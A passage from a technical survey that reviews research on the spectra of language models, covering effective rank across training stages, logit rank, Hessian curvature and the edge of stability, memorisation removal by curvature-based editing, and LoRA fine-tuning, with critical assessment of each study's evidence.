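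Roger and colleagues saw a similar initial collapse when they trained a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series. Its effective rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. A copy that started from the language model's weights showed no such collapse, and its effective rank declined from about 50 to 27. On text, however, the second copy's effective rank dropped from about 165 to 25 as it forgot language and its perplexity rose, so compression can accompany forgetting as well as improvement.

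### Changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further to make it useful. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through three stages of this training for Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour preferred answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

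They link the fall to a loss of variety. On a set of competition maths problems, they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than the DPO version with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256. It had become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but less likely to find rare solutions to harder ones.

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers took OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank and learned the fine-tuning data better, but the improvement did not carry over to a different set of conversations. The amount of pretraining changed along with the rank, so either could be responsible. The evidence on RLVR has a similar weakness, because it comes from one model that went through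 the stages in a fixed order, and nobody changed the effective rank separately to see whether variety changed with it.

### Phases across layers

A trained model also seems to process each token in stages. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a "lens", made up of a matrix and a constant vector, to correct the residual stream so that the unembedding matrix maps it to the model's final prediction. They took the SVD of each correction matrix, kept the input directions it acts on most strongly, and measured how much these directions overlap between neighbouring layers. The overlap rises over the early layers, stays roughly level and then drops.

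| Layers | Average share of depth | Effective rank of activations | Final token readable without a lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | Rises | About 1% of the time |
| Middle | 59% | Mostly steady | 3–10% |
| Late | 21% | Becomes more concentrated | 30–50% |

The lens's top guess already matches the model's final prediction at 20% to 35% of positions in the early layers, and at about 56% in the middle ones. In the late layers, the updates to the residual stream become up to ten times larger and mostly use fewer directions. Lombardo and colleagues infer that early layers produce several candidate tokens, middle layers select among them, and late layers convert the selected token into a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. Most of the additional layers in deeper models belong to the middle phase. In the Qwen models, each extra layer lengthened that phase by about 0.89 layers and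 left the length of the last phase unchanged.

The method looks for one boundary in each half of the network, so it will always produce three phases. Better evidence for the phases is that the boundaries fall in similar places in different models and hardly move when the researchers keep more or fewer directions. A trained lens can also extract information that the model itself doesn't use at that layer. For example, it could predict the next token from the current one alone, since some words usually follow others. The lens's singular values don't reflect how much the activations vary along each direction, the problem that activation-aware compression was designed to avoid. Lombardo and colleagues didn't test their account causally, for example by replacing the supposed candidates in the middle layers and checking whether the final prediction changes accordingly.

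### Detecting hallucinations

If activation spectra change when a model makes things up, a detector could use them to warn users before the model finishes its answer. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector. As the model writes, the detector collects activations from several layers over a sliding window of recent tokens. From each window it computes 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the entropy and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network processes the windows in order and classifies the answer as factual or hallucinated.

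The table gives results for Llama models as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random factual one. Guessing gives 0.5. SelfCheckGPT compares several answers to the same question, while LapEigvals uses the spectra of attention maps.

| Detector | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
| HaloScope | 0.820 | 0.827 | 0.861 |
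| LapEigvals | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.871 |
| INSIDE | 0.753 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.809 |

EigenTrack did best at every size, but the way Ettori and colleagues made the data limits what this shows. They gave the model a passage with either its own question or an unrelated one written by another model. They labelled answers to the matching questions as factual and answers to the unrelated ones as hallucinated, and had a language model check the answers. A detector could therefore do well by recognising that the question doesn't fit the passage, whereas many real hallucinations are wrong answers to sensible questions. EigenTrack's accuracy rose steeply within the first few tokens of an answer. Ettori and colleagues regard this as early warning of an error, but a detector of mismatched questions would probably show the same pattern.

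In a separate test, EigenTrack had to tell legal questions from general ones. It scored 0.924 on the 7B model, compared with 0.921 for ODIN, an older method that needs no examples of the unfamiliar questions. EigenTrack was trained on labelled examples of both kinds of question, so its lead of 0.003 is not evidence that using spectra helps. A fairer baseline would be the same recurrent network trained on simpler summaries of the activations, such as their average size.

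The random-matrix explanation is also doubtful. Ettori and colleagues propose that activations drift towards pure noise when a model hallucinates. For a window of 50 tokens and eight layers of width 4,096, pure noise would give 50 nonzero eigenvalues, all within about 8% of their average. Neighbouring tokens in real text have strongly related activations, so the eigenvalues should not come close to this pattern whether or not the model is hallucinating. Their tests of different feature sets suggest that distance from the noise law may still be a useful feature for a classifier, but this would not mean that the activations have become random.

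Ettori and colleagues trained and tested separate detectors for each model and task. They report no test of a detector on a different dataset or model, so there is no evidence yet that EigenTrack transfers.

### Why next-token scores have limited rank

A model's outputs have a spectrum too, and part of its structure follows from the architecture. The scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, are W_U h, where h is the final vector, with d entries, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. If we stack the final vectors for many contexts as the rows of a matrix H, the table of all their logits is

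L = HW_Uᵀ

H has only d columns, so L cannot have a rank above d. In Llama 3 8B, L has 128,256 columns but a rank of at most 4,096. To turn logits into log-probabilities, we subtract one number from each row, which can raise the rank by one. Subtracting each row's average instead gives centred logits, whose rank is again at most d. Researchers call this limit on rank the softmax bottleneck. It holds even for an untrained model, so it is not a sign of learning.

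### Histories and futures

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a much larger table, the extended logit matrix. Each row corresponds to a history h, a piece of text such as a prompt. Each column pairs a possible continuation f, called a future, with a token z. The entry is the centred logit of z after the model has read h followed by f. The ordinary logit table consists of the columns in which f is empty.

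The softmax bottleneck doesn't force this larger table to have low rank. The block of columns for each future has rank at most d, but different blocks can depend on the history in completely different ways. For example, the logits of a model of width 1 are always a multiple of one fixed vector. If that multiple is 1 when the second half of the text repeats the first half, and 0 otherwise, the ordinary table has rank 1. In the extended table, with histories and futures of equal length, each history has nonzero entries only in the block for the future that repeats it. The rank therefore equals the number of histories, which grows exponentially with their length.

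If the extended table has rank r, we can summarise any history by r numbers and compute the logits after any future as a linear function of those numbers. Golowich and colleagues proved that a model has this property exactly when it is equivalent to a simple kind of recurrent network. The network stores r numbers, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and computes the logits linearly from the result. Transformers are far more complicated, so it would be surprising if such a network could approximate one well.

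### How low is the rank?

Golowich and colleagues built tables with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They tested several models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, on encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, code, maths and web pages. The i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), where α was usually slightly above 0.5. It was 0.536 for OLMo-7B and 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1B, so training creates most of this structure.

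The threshold is α = 0.5 because the squared singular values fall as i^(−2α), and their sum stays finite as the table grows only if 2α is above 1. When α is above 0.5, the number of pieces needed for any chosen accuracy stays bounded as the table grows, but when α is below 0.5, the number needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table.

OLMo-7B's fitted exponent is only just above the threshold of 0.5. Golowich and colleagues left the largest singular value out of the fit. If the other singular values followed the fitted law exactly, 500 pieces would miss about 24% of their total squared size in a table with 10,000 histories. For pure noise of the same shape, 500 pieces would miss about 94%, so the table is far more structured than noise. But in an unlimited table, 500 pieces would miss 61%, and reducing that to 10% would take tens of trillions of pieces. The researchers also note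 that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as they add histories and futures. It could therefore drop below 0.5 for tables larger than anyone can compute.

Squared error treats all tokens alike, so Golowich and colleagues also measured how much the approximation changes the model's next-token probabilities. This error fell steadily as the rank increased, and the pattern was similar in tables with up to 16 times fewer entries. During OLMo-1B's training, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped early and then slowly rose.

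They then tested whether this structure could be used to generate text. They approximated the logits of a target prompt by a weighted sum of the logits of 40,000 other histories, choosing the weights to match the target's logits after 10,000 futures. To continue the prompt, they gave the model only the other histories, each followed by the text generated so far, and combined the resulting logits with the same weights. Over 15 tokens, the predictions were closer to OLMo-1B's own than those of two baselines: an earlier checkpoint, and OLMo-1B when it could see only the last five tokens. When they chose the weights using only the logits for the immediate next token, the method predicted that token well but soon became inaccurate on later ones, so the extended table contains information that the ordinary one lacks. The method still beat both baselines when they shuffled the tokens of the histories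 and futures into nonsense.

This experiment does more than describe a spectrum, because it uses the linear relations to predict what the model will do on new continuations. It doesn't show how the model computes its outputs. It also isn't evidence that a short summary of each history would be enough, since it uses 40,000 weights per prompt.

### A learning guarantee

In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that an algorithm can learn a close copy of any model with approximately low logit rank, in time polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The algorithm must be able to request the model's logits after any text it chooses. Samples of text alone are not enough, because even a model of rank 2 can contain a noisy parity problem, which computer scientists believe no efficient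 algorithm can learn from samples.

The theorem requires the approximation error to shrink quickly as the rank d increases, as d^(−C) for some large constant C. In OLMo-2 1B, the measured error fell only as about d^(−0.1), so the guarantee doesn't yet cover the models that motivated it. At that rate, increasing the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by 37%, and halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a rank-4,000 copy of a tiny model trained on children's stories. The copy wrote mostly readable sentences, though in one an upset baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

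## What does the curvature of the loss show about training?

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits how large a training step can safely be. The Hessian of a large model is too big to store, so researchers estimate its spectrum from its products with chosen vectors.

### Multiplying by a matrix nobody can store

Let θ be the list of all the weights and v a direction of length 1. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, so we can approximate it by computing the gradient on either side of θ:

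Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this formula on models split across many processors. The step ε has to be small enough that the curvature changes little over it, but large enough that rounding errors don't swamp the difference between two nearly equal gradients. In Pythia-160M, the spectrum had clear outliers when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 it looked like the spectrum of a random matrix, so a badly chosen step can hide real structure.

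*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) uses an exact method that differentiates twice. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to the weights. Because v is fixed, the result is Hv. This takes more memory because the software must keep a record of the first differentiation to carry out the second.

### From products to a spectrum

The Lanczos method turns a series of these products into estimates of eigenvalues:

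1. Choose a random vector q₁ of length 1 and compute Hq₁.
2. Record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, the curvature along q₁, and subtract α₁q₁ from Hq₁.
3. Record the length β₁ of what remains, and divide by β₁ to get a new unit vector q₂.
4. Repeat with q₂, this time subtracting the parts of Hq₂ along both q₁ and q₂, and so on.

After m products, we put the α's on the diagonal of a small m by m matrix T and the β's on the diagonals directly above and below. The eigenvalues of T approximate those of H, and the most extreme ones become accurate first because repeated multiplication magnifies the directions of their eigenvectors.

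Stochastic Lanczos quadrature also estimates how many eigenvalues of each size the Hessian has. It weights each eigenvalue of T by the squared first entry of its eigenvector. The weights add up to 1, and each estimates the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues that lie near that eigenvalue of T. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 10, 1 and 0, and q₁ has three equal entries. Two products with H give α₁ = 3.67, β₁ = 4.50 and α₂ = 6.73. The eigenvalues of T are then 9.95, with a weight of 0.34, and 0.45, with a weight of 0.66. The method has nearly found the eigenvalue 10, and it represents the other two by a single value between them.

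In exact arithmetic, step 4 only needs the two latest vectors, because Hqⱼ is already perpendicular to the earlier ones. Rounding errors make it lose this perpendicularity, and the method then finds the same large eigenvalue repeatedly. Granziol saw several of these false copies, called ghosts, after 25 products on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and recommends stopping before 20.

The alternative is to store every vector and keep subtracting the overlaps. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, did this for 1,200 products on a model with 168 million weights, which took about 750 GB of memory. The same number of products on a 120-billion-parameter model would need nearly 600 terabytes. Using fewer products saves memory but misses smaller eigenvalues. According to a rule of thumb that Meterez and colleagues use, m products resolve eigenvalues only down to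 about 1/m² of the largest, which is about a millionth for 1,200 products and a hundredth for ten.

### The bulk and the outliers

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) notes that the loss of a trained network typically curves sharply in a few directions, while most of the curvature eigenvalues are near zero. In image classifiers, the number of large outlier eigenvalues is roughly the number of classes. This is likely because a trained classifier gives all examples of a class similar final activations. A weight change that shifts the scores for those activations affects every example of the class, so their contributions to the curvature add up.

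In a language model, the classes are tokens. Meterez and colleagues trained models with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They used Adam, which rescales each weight's step, so they studied the Hessian both with and without that rescaling. In models trained on batches of 1 or 64 sequences, the rescaled spectrum had a clear break near the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The directions with eigenvalues above the break were mostly in the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The break disappeared with batches of 1,024, probably because Adam's rescaling cancels these outliers when its gradient estimates contain little noise.

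Below the break, the eigenvalues followed an approximate power law, and their eigenvectors were spread across all layer types, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each. To measure this tail, Meterez and colleagues split the Hessian into two parts. One part, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the curvature that would remain if the model's outputs depended linearly on its weights, and it has no negative eigenvalues. The other part comes from the curvature of the outputs themselves. In the tail, the i-th eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix fell as about i^(−0.96), and that of the full Hessian as about i^(−0.65). The exponents barely changed with batch size or Adam's rescaling, but all the measurements come from one model size.

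### A 120-billion-parameter estimate

Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, using passages of Wikipedia text. They found extremely large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards. They suggest that the model had not memorised this text, which might help to explain hallucinations.

The estimate is too rough to support that conclusion. It uses ten products, which can locate the extremes of the spectrum but show almost nothing about the bulk, and it doesn't correct for ghosts. The sequences were only 64 tokens long, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the training data. Granziol and Juarev call the plot only indicative.

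Negative eigenvalues can also come from computing the Hessian on too little text. The lowest eigenvalue of a Hessian computed from a sample is, on average, below that of the true Hessian, because its eigenvector adapts to the noise in the sample. When Granziol measured the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on more of its training data, the negative eigenvalues disappeared. They persisted on Wikipedia text, which Granziol treats as unfamiliar to the model, although Pythia's training data includes Wikipedia articles.

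Even a correct negative eigenvalue describes the loss only over a short distance. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Granziol's most negative estimate was about −82,000. If the curvature stayed constant, moving the weights a distance of 0.01 along the corresponding eigenvector would lower the loss by 4.1, more than the entire loss of a good language model on ordinary text. The curvature must therefore change well before that point.

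### The stability limit

A loss with a single weight shows why sharpness limits the learning rate. If L = λx²/2, the gradient is λx, so a step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. Repeated steps bring x toward the minimum at 0 only if 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1. For a positive λ, this means λ < 2/η. The table shows what happens when η is 0.01, which makes the limit 200.

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Effect on x |
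|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | Halves |
| 150 | −0.5 | Changes sign and halves |
| 200 | −1 | Jumps between two points forever |
| 210 | −1.1 | Changes sign and grows by 10% |
| −10 | 1.1 | Grows by 10% without changing sign |

With a curvature of 210, x is 117 times its original size after 50 steps. Halving the learning rate makes this case stable, with a factor of −0.05, but the negative curvature in the last row would still be unstable, with a factor of 1.05. In a quadratic loss with many weights, gradient descent behaves this way separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the sharpness determines whether it is stable.

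### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks by gradient descent on the whole dataset and found that sharpness rose to about this limit, 2/η, and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they lowered the learning rate, sharpness immediately began to rise again, until it reached the new limit.

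The swings eventually stop growing because sharpness depends on the weights. In the example above, suppose λ depends on a second weight y. The gradient with respect to y is then λ′(y)x²/2, which is negligible while x is small but grows as x swings more widely. Gradient descent then moves y in the direction that lowers λ, and the swings shrink again. Meterez and colleagues cite this as one of several explanations. A quadratic approximation leaves out this effect because it holds the curvature fixed.

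The rise in sharpness before the edge is called progressive sharpening. It is greater with more data, deeper networks and larger batches, according to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025). But it doesn't always happen. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small image classifiers with ten optimisers and learning rates from 0.0000001 upwards. Sharpness fell during training at the lowest rates, rose at middling rates, and reached the limit only at high rates. Below the edge, all ten optimisers gave almost the same curve once Lee and Lee adjusted the learning rates for momentum. In these experiments, the network and the task therefore determined the rise, while the learning rate and optimiser determined where it stopped.

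Sharpness is a poor way to compare finished models, since two models can differ in sharpness simply because their developers used different learning rates. Rescaling the weights can also change sharpness. For example, multiplying a query matrix by 10 and dividing the key matrix by 10 makes the curvature with respect to the key weights 100 times larger without changing what the model computes.

### Does language model training reach the edge?

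Language models train on small random batches, which changes the limit on how sharp the loss can be before training becomes unstable. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and one direction has a curvature of 50 on half the batches and 250 on the rest. The average is 150, below the full-batch limit of 200. But each step multiplies the error in that direction by either 0.5 or −1.5, so the average squared error grows by 25% a step. The sharpness of the average loss therefore isn't enough to determine the limit.

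In *Does LLM Pre-training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the stability limit by simulation. At saved training checkpoints, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and ran the optimiser on it at a range of learning rates. If the simulation stayed bounded at the learning rate used in training but diverged just above it, the model was at the edge of stability. In one case, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

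Cai and colleagues first had to deal with negative curvature, which would make the simulation diverge at every learning rate. They added a term that raised all the eigenvalues just enough to cancel the most negative one. They needed this correction throughout because negative curvature persisted during pretraining, across more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. After the initial warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive one. They call this the edge of convexity. The real training runs remained stable despite the negative curvature.

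The edge of stability was common but not universal:

| Training condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Large batches | At the edge for much of training |
| Batches below a threshold | No instability at any learning rate tested |
| After a moderate drop in the learning rate | Leaves the edge, and may return |
| After a large drop | Leaves the edge and stays away |
| Learning rate far too high | Well beyond the limit, with a worse final loss |

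The batch-size threshold varied between datasets and tended to be higher where models could use larger batches without a worse final loss.

Sharpness also rises during training in larger models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports this progressive sharpening in a model with 7 billion parameters. Its measure is the curvature along the direction of the optimiser's update, which takes fewer than ten evaluations of the loss and doesn't require computing the Hessian.

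Sharpness at the end of pretraining may affect how a model responds to later changes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models forgot less during fine-tuning if their pretraining had explicitly minimised sharpness. They also degraded less under quantisation and random noise in the weights. Larger learning rates and a shorter final decay had similar benefits. The results from explicit minimisation are better evidence that sharpness matters, because changing the learning rate also affects many other things.

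### What changes under Muon

Muon takes an equal step along every singular direction of its momentum, so the limit for gradient descent doesn't carry over. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, mostly studied a version without momentum. For that version, they derived the expected change in the loss after one step:

(η²‖G‖*/2) · (s − 2ρ/η)

Here ‖G‖* is the sum of the gradient's singular values, and s is the curvature along the update divided by that sum. The number ρ is the share of the ideal first-order improvement that remains when the step is computed from a random batch. With the full dataset, ρ is 1. The expected change in the loss is zero when s equals 2ρ/η.

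With gradient descent on the one-weight loss, when the curvature reaches the limit of 200, the loss stops falling, each step exactly reverses the previous one, and any further curvature makes the error grow. Under Muon, these effects need not occur together. In a 130-million-parameter model, s stayed near its limit of 2ρ/η for most of training, so a typical step barely changed the loss immediately, yet the loss fell steadily over longer periods. Successive updates were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine between −0.05 and −0.03, compared with −1 for an exact reversal. With a normal amount of momentum, successive updates pointed in similar directions, with a median cosine of 0.71, while s still hovered near its limit.

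A more general measure of sharpness, which takes the maximum over all updates that Muon could make, was much larger than s and approached 2/η, so the edge of stability persists by this measure. Chen and colleagues also saw s follow its limit in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

In another experiment, doubling the learning rate partway through training made the loss rise at first, but the final loss was lower than with the original rate or half of it. Training at the edge of stability is therefore not a sign that the learning rate is too high.

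### How useful is a quadratic approximation?

Cai and colleagues emphasise that the quadratic approximation fails, since it diverges where real training does not. Meterez and colleagues defend it. They trained a model on 3 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training. From each checkpoint, they trained for another tenth of the run on a quadratic approximation of the loss, then evaluated the resulting weights on the real model. The table shows how long the predicted improvement stayed within 10% of the true one, as a percentage of the whole run. The maximum is 10%, because each test lasted a tenth of the run.

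| Batch size | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

The approximation was nearly useless early in training and very good near the end. A milder version, which treats the model's outputs as linear in the weights but keeps the exact loss function, usually stayed accurate for longer. Both worked late in training because the learning rate was falling, so the weights moved less. With a constant learning rate, the approximation followed real training very poorly.

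Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each group approximated. Meterez and colleagues used the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so their approximation could not diverge in the way Cai and colleagues describe. Meterez and colleagues also got their best results after the learning rate had decayed, which is when Cai and colleagues find that training leaves the edge of stability.

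The two groups disagree about small batches. Meterez and colleagues varied both the learning rate and the batch size by factors of up to four, and found training within a factor of two of instability at every batch size. With small batches, they could offset a higher learning rate by using larger batches, which suggests that noise causes the instability. With batches of 1,024, only the learning rate mattered. They argue that an earlier version of the study by Cai and colleagues missed the instability because its simulations ran for at most 50 steps, which is very little text when batches are small. The October version still uses a fixed number of steps, so the objection still applies. But a factor of two is a loose standard, since Cai and colleagues set their batch-size threshold where the limit was only 10% above the real learning rate. Meterez and colleagues also had to remove the most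 extreme 1% of sequences, because nearly every simulation diverged when those were included.

The two groups also differ on the size of the negative curvature. After adjusting for Adam, Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones with batches of 64, and larger than the positive ones with batches of 1,024. The negative eigenvalues came almost entirely from the up matrices of the feed-forward blocks. They suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active, because these have tiny gradients, which lead Adam to magnify their curvature enormously. Differences in how the groups set up Adam might explain why Cai and colleagues found much smaller values, but nobody has tested this.

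### Separating memorised text from reasoning

Curvature can also help locate what a model has memorised. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found that memorised text depends on the flat directions of the average loss, although earlier work had found that the loss on a single memorised example is unusually sharp. Averaging over many passages can produce this difference. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages has a curvature of 100 along its own direction, and a general skill has a curvature of 1 on every passage. Averaged over a million passages, the curvature along each memorised direction is only 0.0001, while that of the skill is still 1.

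To find these directions, they used K-FAC, an approximation that needs only two small matrices for each weight matrix. For one token, the gradient with respect to a weight matrix is gaᵀ, where a is the input to the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. We can measure the curvature along a rank-one direction uvᵀ by the average of (u·g)²(v·a)². K-FAC treats the two factors as independent, which gives

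average of (u·g)² × average of (v·a)²

The natural directions for u are then the eigenvectors of the average of ggᵀ, and those for v are the eigenvectors of the average of aaᵀ. The curvature for each pair of directions is the product of their eigenvalues. For a gate matrix in Llama 3 8B, the two averages have about 220 million entries in total, and they replace a matrix with 3.4 quadrillion.

Merullo and colleagues rewrote the gate and up matrices of layers 23 to 25 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 as sums of these pairs. They kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They compared this with a plain SVD truncation and with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to remove. The table shows how often each model could still recite a passage exactly.

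| Edit | Memorised training text | Famous quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

No method used the quotations to make its edit, so the quotations test whether each edit removes memorised text in general. K-FAC did far better on them than BalancedSubnet, but plain SVD did almost as well as K-FAC and had a slightly lower perplexity, so the results for this model are weak evidence that finding memorised text depends on curvature. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of the quotations remained after its edit, compared with 39.6% after the SVD edit. It also did better in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with some wrong labels. The classifier gave the correct label for 10.5%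 of the mislabelled images before editing, 66.5% after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit.

The K-FAC edit affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

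In one school maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced accuracy less on facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, than on facts about rare ones. Accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

Merullo and colleagues changed the weights and observed the effect, so their results are causal evidence that recitation, arithmetic and factual recall depend on the deleted components. The results don't show that the model does arithmetic from memory. As they point out, precise calculation might need specialised directions that few texts use, which would also have low average curvature. They also don't claim to have erased the memorised text. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens,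 and they expect some text to return after further training.

K-FAC also leaves out the Hessian terms that link different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested the effect of omitting such terms in a small Qwen model by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors with and without them. Leaving them out gave an average error of 94%. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model directly, so their results don't depend on K-FAC being accurate, but a more accurate Hessian might separate memorisation from other abilities differently.

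*CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC for the opposite purpose, confining new edits to directions of low curvature so that they add information without harming the model's existing abilities. The results of Merullo and colleagues suggest that such edits could still damage the model's knowledge of rare facts, because these facts barely affect the average curvature and the approximation would predict almost no change in the loss.

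## What does fine-tuning change in the spectrum?

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It usually changes the weights only slightly, so a weight matrix often has a similar spectrum before and after. The change may use a few directions or hundreds, and those directions may match the matrix's own singular vectors or be mostly unrelated to them. This depends largely on the training method, and the most popular method limits the number of directions in advance.

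### A change of limited rank

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original matrix W₀, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank of the update. As in low-rank compression, the two factors have r(m + n) entries instead of mn. For a rank of 16 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA therefore trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. α controls the strength of the update. A common choice is α = 2r, which makes the multiplier α/r equal to 2 at every rank.

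LoRA is based on the idea that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension. This dimension is the smallest number d of random directions in weight space such that moving the weights only along those directions gives 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trace LoRA to a 2021 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that a small d was enough for language models. But a small d does not imply low-rank changes, because moving the weights along even one random direction changes every matrix by a full-rank amount. The finding made LoRA plausible, but experiments were needed to show whether it worked.

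### When is a low rank enough?

Very low-rank updates seem to be enough for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning there even at small ranks. One possible reason is that a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, while even a rank-1 update to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers.

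For supervised fine-tuning, the results are mixed. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on an image model with 300 million parameters. Full fine-tuning scored 0.698 and LoRA 0.679, a difference well within the variation between runs, and LoRA ranks above 4 brought no improvement. However, three runs per method may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

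*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used 15 runs per method to train a classifier of unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning reached 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. Both methods used learning rates fixed in advance, but both did best at a quarter of those rates, where LoRA scored 3.4 points higher and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points higher. The learning rate could therefore account for the whole gap. Such mistakes are easy to make because LoRA typically needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer*.

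LoRA has more trouble when a model has to memorise a lot. *GRAFT* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recall which scientific papers match a query. LoRA's recall was 0.230 at rank 128 and 0.237 at rank 256, compared with 0.322 for full fine-tuning. In *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), which tested adapters (trained pairs of B and A) on memorising up to 99 documents, doubling the number of documents required about twice the rank, though with only one run per setting. The same experiments showed that higher ranks need lower learning rates, and that an adapter trained at too high a rate can look as if it has run out of capacity. *GRAFT* used one learning rate for every rank, so its results may understate what its largest adapters could do.

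Full fine-tuning uses more directions than LoRA allows. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a measurement by Biderman and colleagues in which full fine-tuning's updates had 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA adapters. The task may not need all those directions, since nothing in full fine-tuning favors low-rank updates.

### Intruder dimensions

Two models can also score equally well on a task even when fine-tuning changed their weights differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen cut-off, such as 0.5.

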